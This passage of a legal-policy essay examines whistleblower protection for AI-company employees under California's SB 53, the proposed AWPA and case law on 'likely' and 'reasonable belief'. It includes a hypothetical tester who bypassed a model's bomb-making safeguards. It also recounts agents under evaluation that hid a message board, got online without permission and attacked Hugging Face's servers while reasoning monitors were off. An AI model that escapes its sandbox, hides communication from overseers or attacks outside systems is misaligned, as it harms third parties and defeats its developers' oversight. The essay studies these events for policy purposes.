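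In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They describe the amendment as an improvement because it covers contractors, but the AWPA covers them too.

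The House passed its version of the defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, but the Senate had not begun its debate, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A vote to start had failed on 14 July because Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the level of spending, both unrelated to whistleblowers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that lobbyists were still writing to the armed services committees of both chambers about the bill in October. If the Senate never debates amendments on the floor, Grassley and Coons will have to persuade the negotiators to put theirs into the final text.

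Another federal proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect only reports of violations. The discussion draft, by Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), would cover employees and independent contractors who lawfully report a violation of federal AI law, according to a summary from Trahan's office (*Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the lack of effective whistleblower protection a serious defect, arguing that the provision adds little because state laws, including California's, already protect reports of violations. This argument slightly understates the provision's value, since section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code does not cover contractors.

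The draft would also broaden what a violation trigger covers by adding federal requirements. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents and hire licensed auditors to judge whether their precautions were adequate. But Bullock finds it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's precautions inadequate. If the company had no duty to act on that finding, an employee who reported its inaction might again have no violation to cite.

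The draft could weaken protection for California employees. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and some commentators quoted by Bullock expect this to include SB 53. An employee could argue that section 1107.1 regulates how companies treat their staff, not how they develop models, but a court might treat SB 53 as a whole. She would then lose existing protection for reporting a danger and get protection for reporting a violation instead. Obernolte and Trahan may not want this result. Legal 500 lists Obernolte as a co-sponsor of the AWPA, and according to Bullock, Trahan's office has signalled that it might improve the whistleblower section. As of summer 2026, neither had introduced the draft as a bill.

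A 2025 Colorado bill expressly covered risks "even if" no law had been broken, but it did not become law. Even in a statute that already lists danger separately from illegality, that phrase would have made it harder for a judge to read the law as mainly concerned with illegal conduct, as the trial judge in *Cueto* read New York's law.

### The test case under each law

The table compares the AI-specific triggers. The defence-bill amendment does not have its own row because it is nearly identical to the AWPA.

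| Law or bill | Trigger | Threshold | Belief required | Persons covered | Does it protect the tester? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, danger | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in a single incident of a listed kind | Reasonable cause to believe | Employees responsible for risks of critical safety incidents | Almost certainly not |
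| SB 53, violation | Breach of SB 53's rules for developers | None | Reasonable cause to believe | The same employees; others through section 1102.5 | No |
| AWPA, danger | Failure to respond appropriately to a danger from AI | Substantial and specific | Reasonable belief | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Probably, if 1% is enough |
| AWPA, security | Lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI | None | Reasonable belief | As above | No |
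| Great American AI Act draft | Violation of federal AI law | None | Probably reasonable belief | Employees and independent contractors | No |

SB 53 does not protect the tester, because the bomb is conventional, which is not one of the four listed types of weapon, and a human attacker would be in charge throughout. The size of the danger has little to do with it. If every death toll between 20 and 200 were equally likely, about 83% of the attacks she fears would pass the law's threshold by killing more than 50 people, and others would pass it once serious injuries were counted. Her lawyer might argue that a model with bypassed safeguards has evaded its developer's control, but the more natural reading is that the user has evaded that control and the model is doing as the user asks.

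The tester may not even be a covered employee. If she assesses only conventional weapons, she is not assessing the risk of a critical safety incident, because SB 53 does not count a conventional bombing as one. But most testers work on several hazards, so this probably would not decide her case.

She would have a strong claim to protection if she had found the same weakness in the model's safeguards against requests for help with a nerve agent, with the same 1% chance and expected toll. She would need to show that the help was expert-level and that similar information was not already available elsewhere. Both of her reports went to recipients that section 1107.1 recognises.

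The AWPA would serve her better because its coverage does not depend on the attacker's choice of weapon. If her managers heard her out and still planned to release the model unchanged, she had good reason to think that they had failed to respond appropriately. If they had promised to strengthen the safeguards before release, the company could argue that she reported outside the company too soon. It could also argue that she reported to an agency the bill does not cover. The bill refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without limiting this to federal ones, but Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add state attorneys general by name, which suggests that they see some doubt about whether the bill already covers them. She would also face the same argument over a 1% chance as under the WPA.

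The definitions in the remaining rows do not cover her case. Her employer has broken neither SB 53 nor any federal AI law, and a user who gets dangerous answers from a model has not acquired the model itself.

### The case for a narrow trigger

Legislators had reasons for SB 53's limits, though the limits can look arbitrary when someone, like the tester, falls just outside them. In their findings, legislators call for "targeted interventions" and for tracking the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. They also acknowledge that less advanced models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation. California was regulating a new subject, and it is usually easier to widen a law that has worked than to fix one that has caused many lawsuits.

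Limiting the trigger to certain employees should also improve the quality of reports. LawAI accepts that the people responsible for critical safety incidents are likely best placed to judge whether a risk is real. An attorney general's office has few specialists in biological weapons or AI, and 20 careful reports may help it more than 2,000 from people who have read something worrying in an internal chat channel. A high threshold also keeps trade secrets inside the company unless a great deal is at stake. Even Gantt, who prefers the AWPA, accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in protecting those secrets.

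A list of dangers also gives employers some of the advance notice they get from a violation trigger, and employees can usually tell before speaking up whether their concern is on the list.

That argument supports some of SB 53's limits much better than others. A tester can check whether a weapon is chemical or conventional, but can only guess whether an attack would injure 40 people or 60, because that depends on the attacker, the place and the time of day. LawAI worries that the threshold of 50 will deter people from reporting because nobody can calculate the number of casualties in advance. A legislature that wanted a narrow and predictable trigger could keep the list of hazards and drop the casualty threshold.

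SB 53 may include a casualty count because it uses almost the same definition of catastrophic risk to determine which warnings are protected and what companies must assess, publish and report. Companies that fail in those duties face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A high threshold is reasonable for duties that require money and staff time. It is harder to justify for a rule that only forbids companies to punish people for giving warnings, since an official who receives a warning about 30 possible deaths can decide that it is not serious enough to act on.

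From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual anonymized summary of the whistleblower reports he has reviewed, which will provide some evidence of how the law's definition of a reportable danger works in practice. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It does not have to review the definitions of catastrophic risk and covered employee, which determine whether an employee may report a danger.

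## Warnings of unlikely or unprecedented catastrophes

SB 53 sets a minimum number of casualties for a catastrophic risk but no minimum probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". The WPA and the AWPA set no minimum probability either. Legislators wrote the older danger triggers with familiar hazards in mind, such as cracked rails and faulty cooling systems. A judge who doubts a warning about one of those hazards can ask how often it has caused an accident. No such record exists for a new kind of AI model, so the judge has to rely on someone's estimate or treat the lack of past disasters as a reason to doubt the warning.

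A clean record is weak evidence of safety here, as it was in Richard Herman's case. Suppose developers had released 100 comparable models and none had led to an attack. Even if the true chance of an attack were 3% per release, three times the tester's estimate, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no attacks. So the record could not show that her estimate of 1% was too high.

Her employer could also fairly call her 1% figure a guess. To reach it, she had to estimate how likely it was that someone who wants to kill people would try the model, get past its safeguards, build a working bomb, and go unnoticed by the police. If each estimate is wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as 0.06% or as high as 16%. The employer's own view that the risk is negligible would rest on the same four estimates.

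### What "likely" and "material" mean

In the United States, the factors from Teresa Chambers's case make likelihood one consideration among several. In Britain, likelihood is written into the Employment Rights Act 1996. The Act protects workers who disclose information they reasonably believe tends to show one of several problems, including that someone is likely to break a legal obligation or that a person's health or safety is "likely to be endangered".

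The best-known ruling on the word "likely" is *Kraus v Penna Plc and Another*, which the Employment Appeal Tribunal decided in November 2003 (reported in 2004). According to the Law Gazette's *Public interest disclosures*, Paul Kraus, a human resources consultant, told a director of a client company that its planned redundancies could breach employment law. He soon lost the work and claimed that the warning was the reason. The tribunal rejected his claim. It held that "likely" requires more than a possibility or a risk, and that the worker's information must tend to show that a breach is more probable than not.

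If applied to disasters, that reading would exclude almost every useful warning, including the tester's. But the ruling concerned breaches of legal obligations, not danger. In 2007 the Court of Appeal overturned another part of the ruling, on whether the obligation had to exist at all (*Court of Appeal rules on meaning of qualifying disclosure*, 2007), but it did not change the reading of "likely". The 1996 act also uses the word in more than one sense. A dismissed whistleblower who asks for interim relief, an order that protects her position until the full hearing, must show that she is "likely" to win, which means significantly more than "more likely than not", according to the tribunal in *Mrs G Wilson v Diageo Scotland Limited*.

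The wording on health and safety also leaves a way around *Kraus*, because it requires that a person is likely to be endangered, not that he is likely to be hurt. Someone working under a loose scaffold is in danger now, even if the scaffold will probably stand for another month. A tribunal could therefore accept that "likely" means more than 50% and still protect a warning about a 1% chance of many deaths, if it agreed that a 1% chance puts people in danger.

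When a hazard is familiar, tribunals seem to accept warnings about it without considering whether the harm is likely. Employment Cases Update's *Norbrook Laboratories (GB) Ltd v Shaw* describes a manager who had e-mailed his employer about the dangers of driving in winter weather. The appeal tribunal held that the e-mails, taken together, could qualify for protection. The parties argued about whether the e-mails contained enough information, not about whether a crash was more likely than not, although on any one journey a crash was plainly unlikely. Everyone knows that icy roads are dangerous, but an employee who warns about an AI model cannot count on the judge to know its dangers already.

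California courts have not yet interpreted "foreseeable and material". An employer might argue that a harm without precedent is not foreseeable. If courts agreed, SB 53 would protect very little, because the law's list of catastrophic risks includes a model that evades its developer's control, and no such event had killed 50 people when legislators passed it. It is harder to predict how a court would read "material". In a 1988 case about what companies must tell investors, the US Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A small chance of a very large disaster could be material if a California court did the same, but if the court took the word to mean "considerable", a small chance might not qualify however many people were at risk.

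### A probability threshold that depends on the stakes

The investors' rule has a simple arithmetical form. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the probability that a report would avert it, and *K* the cost of the report to society. The expected benefit of the report is *p* × *r* × *L*, so a law that brings the report about is worth having when

*p* > *K* / (*rL*).

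The calculation assumes that the employee would keep quiet without protection. If she would have spoken anyway, protection changes what happens to her but not whether the disaster occurs.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated each year) gives a rough value for *L*, currently $14.2 million per death prevented. This figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death.

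Suppose a report costs society $5 million. The table gives the lowest probability of disaster at which the report is worth protecting.

| Deaths in the disaster | Loss | If the report has a 10% chance of averting it | If the report has a 50% chance of averting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.42 billion | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | $142 billion | 0.035% | 0.007% |
| 1 million | $14.2 trillion | 3.5 in a million | 0.7 in a million |

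No single probability threshold suits all these cases. A law that required a 1% chance would protect some reports that are not worth their cost when 100 lives are at risk, and would exclude reports worth thousands of times their cost when a million lives are at risk.

At 110 deaths, the midpoint of the tester's range, the loss would be about $1.56 billion, so a 1% chance of it is an expected loss of $15.6 million. To be worth $5 million, her report would need at least a 32% chance of averting the attack. If the toll were 200, an 18% chance would be enough. If it were 20, the report would not be worth $5 million even if it were certain to work. These figures leave out injuries and damage, which would lower the chance required.

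Whether her report has a 32% chance of working depends on who receives it. Her managers could fix the safeguard, but they have already heard her concerns and fired her. The attorney general has no clear power to stop a lawful release. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, cite an AIWI survey of frontier-company employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They also report that the attorney general's office was hiring an AI expert. That might improve her chances, but 32% still looks optimistic.

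However, the assumed cost may be too high. Most of the cost of a warning comes from delaying a useful product, which happens only if an official or the company acts on the warning. Whoever orders the delay can weigh its costs with more evidence. The report itself takes up investigators' time, causes some disruption and puts trade secrets at some risk. If these harms were valued at $500,000, the tester's report would need only about a 3% chance of averting the attack to be worthwhile.

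A court should not include *r* in the legal test, even though the calculation depends on it. An employee usually cannot know what an agency will do with her report. If protection depended on the odds of success, employees would have the least protection where officials had the weakest powers, regardless of whether the warning was sound.

### Why large stakes cannot be enough

The same formula gives absurd results if the feared loss is large enough. If a disaster would kill 8 billion people, and the cost is still $5 million and the chance of averting it still 10%, the threshold is less than one in 2 billion. Nobody can tell a probability that small from zero. Any employee who said that her company's work might end humanity would qualify, whatever her reasons. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who persuades a man to hand over his wallet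 by promising an astronomically large reward.

Opponents of the warning could use the same trick by claiming a one in a billion chance that delaying the model would also delay a discovery that saves everyone. That would enormously increase the expected harm from the report, and the result of the calculation would then depend only on which side had imagined the larger number.

Experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, so asking for a better estimate does not help much. A legal test could instead be based on the support for the employee's fear. This support could be a described causal path from the company's conduct to the harm, test results, or a near miss, meaning an event in which the same failure occurred without the disaster.

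The easiest support an employee can give for a warning is a causal path to the disaster. Requiring one excludes general complaints, such as the EPA critic's in the Senate committee's example, and gives investigators specific claims to check. But an articulate employee can write a path to almost any disaster. Each step she adds makes the story more vivid and less probable, since every step has to happen. A court that looked only for detail would therefore favor well-told warnings even when they were improbable.

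Test results help the tester because they are harder to invent and another specialist can try to reproduce them. But the employer controls the testing, as Frank Bordell complained of General Electric, and an AI company could avoid awkward results by not running the test.

A near miss is the most persuasive evidence for a warning because part of the prediction has already come true. But it may come too late, or not at all if the first failure is the catastrophe. People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. Hot gas leaked past the space shuttle's booster seals on flights that returned safely, which made the next leak look more acceptable.

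### What a warning in June 2026 could have shown

OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks using software tools, broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The episode allows a comparison of these three kinds of support because OpenAI published a dated account of it, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

In many of the training runs that began in May, OpenAI gave the agents no internet access and no way to communicate with one another. But on 12 May an agent left a note for others in Artifactory, a service that supplied their software packages, and the service became a message board. On 26 May an agent used Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know that the message board existed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced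 to agents using the board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On 11 July, OpenAI agents looking for a way to pass a very difficult hacking test got into Hugging Face's production systems. A review by the research institute METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

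Suppose a member of the team that had seen the activity in May also knew of the new alert and had written to a federal agency on 28 June. She could have reported a near miss, with records showing that agents had repeatedly got online without permission. She could have named the service they used and explained that OpenAI was testing their hacking skills without the safeguards it applied to its public products. She could also have described a path to harm, in which an agent stuck on a hacking task goes online and attacks someone else's computers to find the answer.

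She could not have described every step. The agents used previously unknown software flaws, and she would have had no good reason to name Hugging Face as the target. Agents had probed the site on 13 May through two hijacked user accounts, but an outside researcher worked this out only months later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. A court that required a complete account of how the harm would happen would have called her warning speculative, even though it would have come true within two weeks.

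Her greater difficulty, under SB 53 and most other danger triggers, would have been showing that the harm could be large enough. She would have had to say that the next target might be a hospital or a power grid, and in June she had no example of agents breaking into any outside company's servers. An employee who gives a similar warning now can cite the July attack. A modest incident may often make a warning about a much larger, unprecedented harm credible.

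Her report also might not have prevented anything. The researcher who found the May activity thinks that catching it then could have stopped the July attack, and OpenAI accepts that early signals should have led to a faster response. But after an outage on 4 July, before the attack, the company blocked a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt Artifactory. By 8 July the agents were back online and had a new message board. A report that led only to another repair might not have stopped the attack either. Stopping the evaluations probably would have, but the people who had the alert on 27 June saw no need to do that.

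Two OpenAI employees gave a vaguer warning months before the attack. They e-mailed executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report in DT Next. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously.

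| Warning | Causal path | Test results or records | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester's | Yes | Yes | No |
| The imagined report of 28 June | In outline | Yes | Yes |
| The e-mails about monitoring, as reported | No | No | No |
| Daniel Kokotajlo's call to "pivot to safety" | No | No | No |

The e-mails fail all three tests, yet they identified a real fault. OpenAI later found that its monitors of the models' written reasoning had not been running on the relevant evaluations. It estimates that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The Senate committee's nuclear engineer also had evidence that a safeguard on something dangerous was missing or inadequate. A sensible test would count such evidence as support even when the employee has no results, partly because a missing monitor produces none.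 Kokotajlo's remark to Altman would still not qualify, since it identified no particular fault.

Hindsight favours the e-mails, as it does the warnings about Challenger and Titan, because reporters went looking for them after the attack.

### The case against protecting speculative alarms

Weak reports do harm even if officials don't act on them, because they take attention from strong ones. If an agency receives 200 reports a year, has time to investigate 20 and cannot tell good ones from bad at first sight, a report of a real danger has a 10% chance of being investigated. If a stricter legal test cut the number of reports to 40 without losing the good ones, the chance would rise to 50%. In the earlier calculation, with a cost of $5 million, a 50% chance would be enough to make the tester's report worth protecting, provided that an investigation would avert the attack. How much weak reports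 about AI reduce the attention given to strong ones is unknown, and for now too few reports may be a greater problem than too many.

False alarms also burden the company, though developers already tolerate some. For the most severe automated alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule is sensible when the pause may last an afternoon. A government inquiry can last for months, so an agency can reasonably ask for more evidence before starting one. But protecting the employee does not require the agency to open an inquiry.

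The more serious objection is that employees could use a warning to protect their jobs. Personnel Today's *Tribunal ruling clarifies whistleblowing regulations* (2003) welcomed the Kraus ruling as an obstacle to "speculative claims" by disgruntled former employees. Warnings of unprecedented dangers are particularly useful for this purpose because nobody can disprove them. An engineer who expects to lose her job the next day could write that the company's next model might escape and kill millions. A burden of proof as heavy as California's could then make her hard to dismiss. Requiring warnings to cite test results, a near miss or an identifiable missing safeguard would not stop every such claim, but such evidence is much harder to produce overnight than a prediction.

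## Reasonable belief and the whistleblower who turns out to be wrong

An employee can base a warning on good test results and still be wrong. Most modern whistleblower laws protect her anyway if she had a reasonable belief. This means that she must actually have held the belief and that a reasonable person with the same training and information could have held it. New York's old law had no such rule, so Frank Bordell had to prove an actual violation and could not.

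### What the employee has to prove

The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board hears appeals from employees who claim retaliation under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on financial misconduct. The board explained both halves of the test in *Sylvester v. Parexel International LLC* (2011).

The subjective half concerns what the employee believed. The best evidence is usually what she wrote before the dispute, such as her notes, her messages to colleagues and the report itself. Her education also matters, because a specialist may have known of an innocent explanation that would not occur to a non-specialist.

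An employee who plays down her warning to save her job may weaken her claim if she loses the job anyway. Yeong-Ah Soh, a physicist at Imperial College London, told the college in 2011 that students said a colleague had told them what would be in an exam. When the college accused her of making a vexatious allegation, she wrote that she had never accused him of improper conduct. Her lawyer later told the Employment Appeal Tribunal that she had always believed him guilty. In *Dr Y-A Soh v Imperial College of Science, Technology and Medicine* (2015), the appeal judges held that her letter was evidence from which the first tribunal could find that she had not believed this.

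The objective half of the reasonable-belief test depends on the knowledge available to a reasonable person in the same circumstances, with the same training and experience. Useful evidence includes the documents the employee had seen, the methods normally used in her field, and whether colleagues with the same data drew the same conclusion. Facts the company kept from her should not count against her.

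Expertise can help or hurt a whistleblower's claim that her belief was reasonable. The Administrative Review Board cited a case in which a court found it reasonable for an employee with limited education to rely on what her employer had told her, but suggested that a legal expert might face a higher standard. By the same reasoning, the tester can base a belief on results a layperson could not interpret, but a court can expect her to notice errors a layperson would miss.

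A whistleblower does not have to explain to her managers why her belief is reasonable, though a written explanation would be good evidence later. The board also warned that this half of the test often depends on disputed facts, so judges should seldom decide it before a hearing.

Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, recommend a similar test for AI statutes, protecting a disclosure if a reasonable person with similar expertise, in equivalent circumstances, "would believe the same". But if four of ten competent testers looking at the same results thought the release dangerous, a reasonable tester *could* think so, but it is hard to say that a reasonable tester *would*. AI specialists disagree so much about catastrophic risk that a legislature should probably choose "could".

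### Breeden and the threshold set by law

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001) that an employee of a Nevada school district failed the objective half of the test. In 1994 she was reviewing files on job applicants with her male supervisor and a male colleague. The supervisor read out a sexually explicit remark that one applicant had made to a co-worker, and said he didn't know what it meant. The colleague said he would explain later, and both men chuckled. Breeden complained to the supervisor and other officials, and later claimed that the district had punished her for complaining.

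The court held that no one could reasonably believe the incident had broken the federal law against discrimination at work. Sexual harassment breaks that law only if it is severe or pervasive enough to change the conditions of the victim's job and create an abusive environment. The court considered this, at worst, an isolated incident that was nowhere near "extremely serious".

Breeden had described the incident accurately, but she was mistaken about how bad the conduct had to be before the law forbade it, a threshold that few employees could state. The ruling also encourages employees to wait until the conduct gets worse, even though the law is meant to stop it early.

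The same difficulty can arise when protection depends on a substantial danger. An employee may describe a model's behaviour correctly and still lose if a court thinks no reasonable person could consider the danger substantial. *Breeden* is a discrimination case, but the Administrative Review Board has noted that courts apply a similar standard of reasonableness under Sarbanes-Oxley.

### Sarbanes-Oxley before and after Sylvester

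Kathy Sylvester and Theresa Neuschafer worked in Baltimore for Parexel, a company that tests drugs for manufacturers. By their account, Neuschafer, a research nurse, noticed in March 2006 that the charts of four people in a drug trial lacked the times of some tests. A colleague filled in the current time instead of the actual test times. Both women reported this as false data, and a manager told Neuschafer that it was "no big deal". Parexel dismissed both women within five months.

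A Labor Department judge dismissed their claims without a hearing, partly because their reports did not "definitively and specifically" relate to any of the frauds or securities violations listed in Sarbanes-Oxley. The phrase came from nuclear-safety cases, in which courts had used it to limit a vague catch-all clause. The board had applied it to Sarbanes-Oxley claims in 2006, although that act has no such clause, and several courts had adopted it without examining its origin. In 2009 one federal appeals court required an employee's theory of shareholder fraud to "at least approximate" the basic elements of a securities fraud claim, which include intent and economic loss. A nurse who sees a false time on a chart is unlikely to know whether any investor relied on it.

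The full board reversed the decision in May 2011. It held that the women needed only a reasonable belief that the conduct broke one of the listed laws, and that they did not have to prove or even approximate the elements of fraud. An employee may also report a violation that has not happened yet if she reasonably believes, based on facts she knows, that it is likely. The board reasoned that Congress wanted to prevent fraud "in its earliest stages" as well as expose it. The board did not rule out rejecting complaints about trivial matters.

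The board did not decide whether the women's belief was reasonable, and sent the case back for more evidence. Two of its judges wrote separately that the board had left open whether the old phrase survived as a requirement. They would have treated the phrase only as a factor to weigh. An opinion in the later case *Jeffrey Wiest v. Thomas Lynch* gave the decision a broader reading, describing the board's response to the women's complaints as in effect "good enough".

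The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, abandoned the old phrase in *Nielsen v. AECOM Technology Corporation* (2014). Christian Nielsen had complained that a subordinate was letting people mark fire-safety designs as approved before anyone had reviewed them, according to the law firm Orrick (2014). Constantine Cannon's *Second Circuit Clarifies Reach of Sarbanes-Oxley Whistleblower Retaliation Protections* quotes the court's explanation that many potential whistleblowers "are unlikely to be trained to recognize legally actionable conduct". Nielsen still lost, because the court thought it unreasonable to believe that one employee's failure to review designs broke any of the laws on the list.

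Relaxing the test therefore did little to help a man whose concern was fire safety, because he still needed a reasonable belief about securities law or fraud. Under a danger trigger, he would have needed a reasonable belief that unreviewed fire-safety designs were dangerous, which someone in his job is far better able to judge.

Not every statute requires the whistleblower's belief to be objectively reasonable. In *Ziparo v. CSX Transportation* (2021), the Second Circuit explained that its ruling in *Nielsen* rested on the words "reasonably believes" in Sarbanes-Oxley. A law that requires only good faith, such as the one for railway workers, need not include the objective requirement.

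### Babula and the offence that did not exist

British courts had to decide whether an employee could be wrong about the law and still be protected as a whistleblower. The England and Wales Court of Appeal considered this in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), a claim brought by an American lecturer. In 2004 his students told him that their previous lecturer had used business classes to teach religion, and had told Muslim students that he wished for an attack like September 11 in London. Babula thought the college had known and done nothing. He told the CIA and the FBI and, on their advice, the London police.

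Babula said he believed the lecturer had committed the crime of inciting racial hatred. A tribunal chairman rejected his claim because the lecturer had divided his class by religion, not by race, and inciting religious hatred was not yet a crime. The chairman felt bound by the earlier ruling against Paul Kraus, under which a worker could be wrong about the facts but not about whether a legal duty existed. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld the decision.

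The Court of Appeal reversed it. Lord Justice Wall held that a belief can be both reasonable and wrong, even when the mistake is about the law. Guy Dehn, director of the charity Public Concern at Work, told the Law Gazette (2007) that the old rule, taken seriously, would have required employees to get legal advice before blowing the whistle.

Wall also held that "reasonable belief" means the same thing for all six kinds of wrongdoing or danger that British law covers, according to the summary in *Babula v Waltham Forest College*. One of the six is danger to health or safety. An employee who reasonably but mistakenly warns of a danger should therefore get the same protection as one who reasonably but mistakenly reports a crime.

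*Babula* is hard to reconcile with *Breeden*. Both employees misunderstood what the law forbade. An ordinary person could easily confuse hatred based on race with hatred based on religion, whereas the American judges thought it obvious that one crude remark was not enough to break the law. But Breeden might fairly have said that "severe or pervasive" is also a lawyer's distinction. The size of the harm Babula feared may have made his mistake more sympathetic, although the legal test does not include it.

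### When a prediction counts as a mistake

Courts developed the reasonable belief doctrine mainly for mistakes about facts and law, which an investigator can usually discover afterwards. Mistaken forecasts are harder to discover, as these examples show.

| Kind of mistake | Example | What could settle it later |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | A tester unknowingly uses an old version of a model, and the safeguards on the new version work | Repeating the test on the new version |
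| Law | An employee reports a breach of an export order that officials have already lifted | Checking the order |
| Prediction | A tester thinks there is a 1% chance of an attack within a year, and none happens | Usually nothing |

When Imperial investigated Soh's colleague, it could find out what he had told his students. According to the first tribunal, he had told them a formula that was important enough to be in the syllabus and was worth one mark out of 44. No similar check exists for a forecast of 1%.

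A year without an attack is only weak evidence that the tester was wrong. Suppose a judge thinks the annual chance of an attack is equally likely to be 1%, as the tester estimated, or 0.01%, as the company might claim. After a year with no attack, the judge should lower the probability that the tester is right from 50% to 49.8%. It would take about 220 such years to lower it to 10%. An attack in the first year would raise it to 99%.

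A more confident forecast is easier to test. If the tester had put the chance at 90%, one quiet year would cut the probability that she was right from 50% to 9%. She would probably have been wrong, but a court would still have to decide whether her belief was reasonable when she reported it.

A warning can also look wrong because it worked. If an employee complains, the company quietly strengthens the safeguard, and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether her complaint prevented an attack or whether none would have happened anyway.

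Forecasts also raise a problem under the subjective half. Because the tester believes there will probably be no attack, a company could argue that she never really believed in the danger. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's reasoning in Soh's case answers this argument. British law protects information that, in the worker's reasonable belief, "tends to show" one of the listed problems, and the judges distinguished believing that something is true from believing that information tends to show it. The first tribunal had asked whether Soh believed that her colleague was undermining the exam system, when it should have asked whether she believed that the students' account tended to show this. Likewise, the tester must believe that her results are evidence of a danger, but she need not expect an attack. The American WPA supports the same reading, since it refers to information that an employee "reasonably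 believes evidences" a danger.

A tribunal could still find the tester's forecast unreasonable if she had ignored a result that contradicted hers, made an arithmetical error that any competent colleague would have caught, or assumed without any basis that thousands of terrorists used the model. Her account of the tests needs more care than her estimate. In an earlier case quoted in the *Babula* judgment, the appeal tribunal held that the more a worker claims to know something directly, the more it matters whether she believed it was true. An estimate that later looks too high would not defeat the tester's claim, but a false statement that she had bypassed the safeguard probably would, because she ran the tests herself.

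### Reasons to protect mistakes, and the costs

The main reason to protect employees whose warnings turn out to be wrong is that a warning is most useful before anyone can prove it. If the law protected only those whose predictions came true, an employee who correctly saw a 1% chance of disaster would have a 1% chance of protection. She would be safer waiting until the danger was obvious, when her warning would be much less useful.

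Some evidence suggests that employees' reports are valuable overall. Ganz and Koch cite a finding that, in other industries, whistleblowers bring to light 40% of fraud and internal audits only 16.5%. But this finding does not measure how many whistleblowers are right, and it is a weak guide to warnings about harm that has not happened, because fraud leaves records that an investigator can check.

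A report that accuses a particular person can do serious harm. Soh's colleague went through a disciplinary investigation before the college cleared him. The college then dismissed Soh in January 2012. Her claims, most of them about discrimination, took an 18-day hearing, and the appeal ruling came more than four years after her original remarks. But the first tribunal thought she had been "accurate, and misunderstood", so the college's reading of her words may have caused much of the harm. A warning about a model's safeguards usually accuses nobody of cheating, although the manager who approved the release may well take it as a personal criticism.

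Data from company reporting systems are a better measure of how common reports are than of how often they are right. NAVEX, which sells such systems, has a database covering 4,052 organisations and 2.37 million reports, according to *Whistleblowing* (2026). The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, a record. The share of reports that investigators substantiated fell slightly, according to NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026). Investigators substantiated only 18% of retaliation complaints worldwide in 2024, according to JD Supra's *Signals Show Heightened Stress on Workplace Cultures*.

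The other 82% were not necessarily false, because retaliation depends on an employer's motive, which is hard to prove, and the organisation receiving the complaint normally investigates itself. Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC (2025), found large differences between companies in how often they substantiated reports. Some of this variation probably reflects how companies investigate rather than how honest or careful their employees are.

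These figures are even less useful for AI forecasts. An investigator could confirm that the tester had bypassed the safeguard, but could not substantiate a 1% chance of an attack in the same way. To judge the accuracy of employees' warnings, an agency would have to record the probabilities they gave and compare many of them with what happened. If employees gave 300 independent warnings, each estimating a 1% chance of an attack, about three attacks would suggest that the estimates were sound, and 30 would suggest that they were much too low. Collecting that many warnings would take years, and a clear answer could require attacks that nobody should want.

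### If no attack follows

Suppose the tester had worked in New York, where current law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger. The company releases the model, a year passes without an attack, and her case comes to trial.

She should easily meet the subjective half if her notes contain the 1% estimate and she has not changed her account. On the objective half, the company would point to the year without an incident. A judge should give this almost no weight, because it barely affects the estimate and she could not have known about it when she made her report. What she knew at the time would matter much more. She could lose if her managers had shown her that the release version had an extra filter that blocked her method and she had ignored it, but her mistake would be reasonable if they had kept the filter secret.

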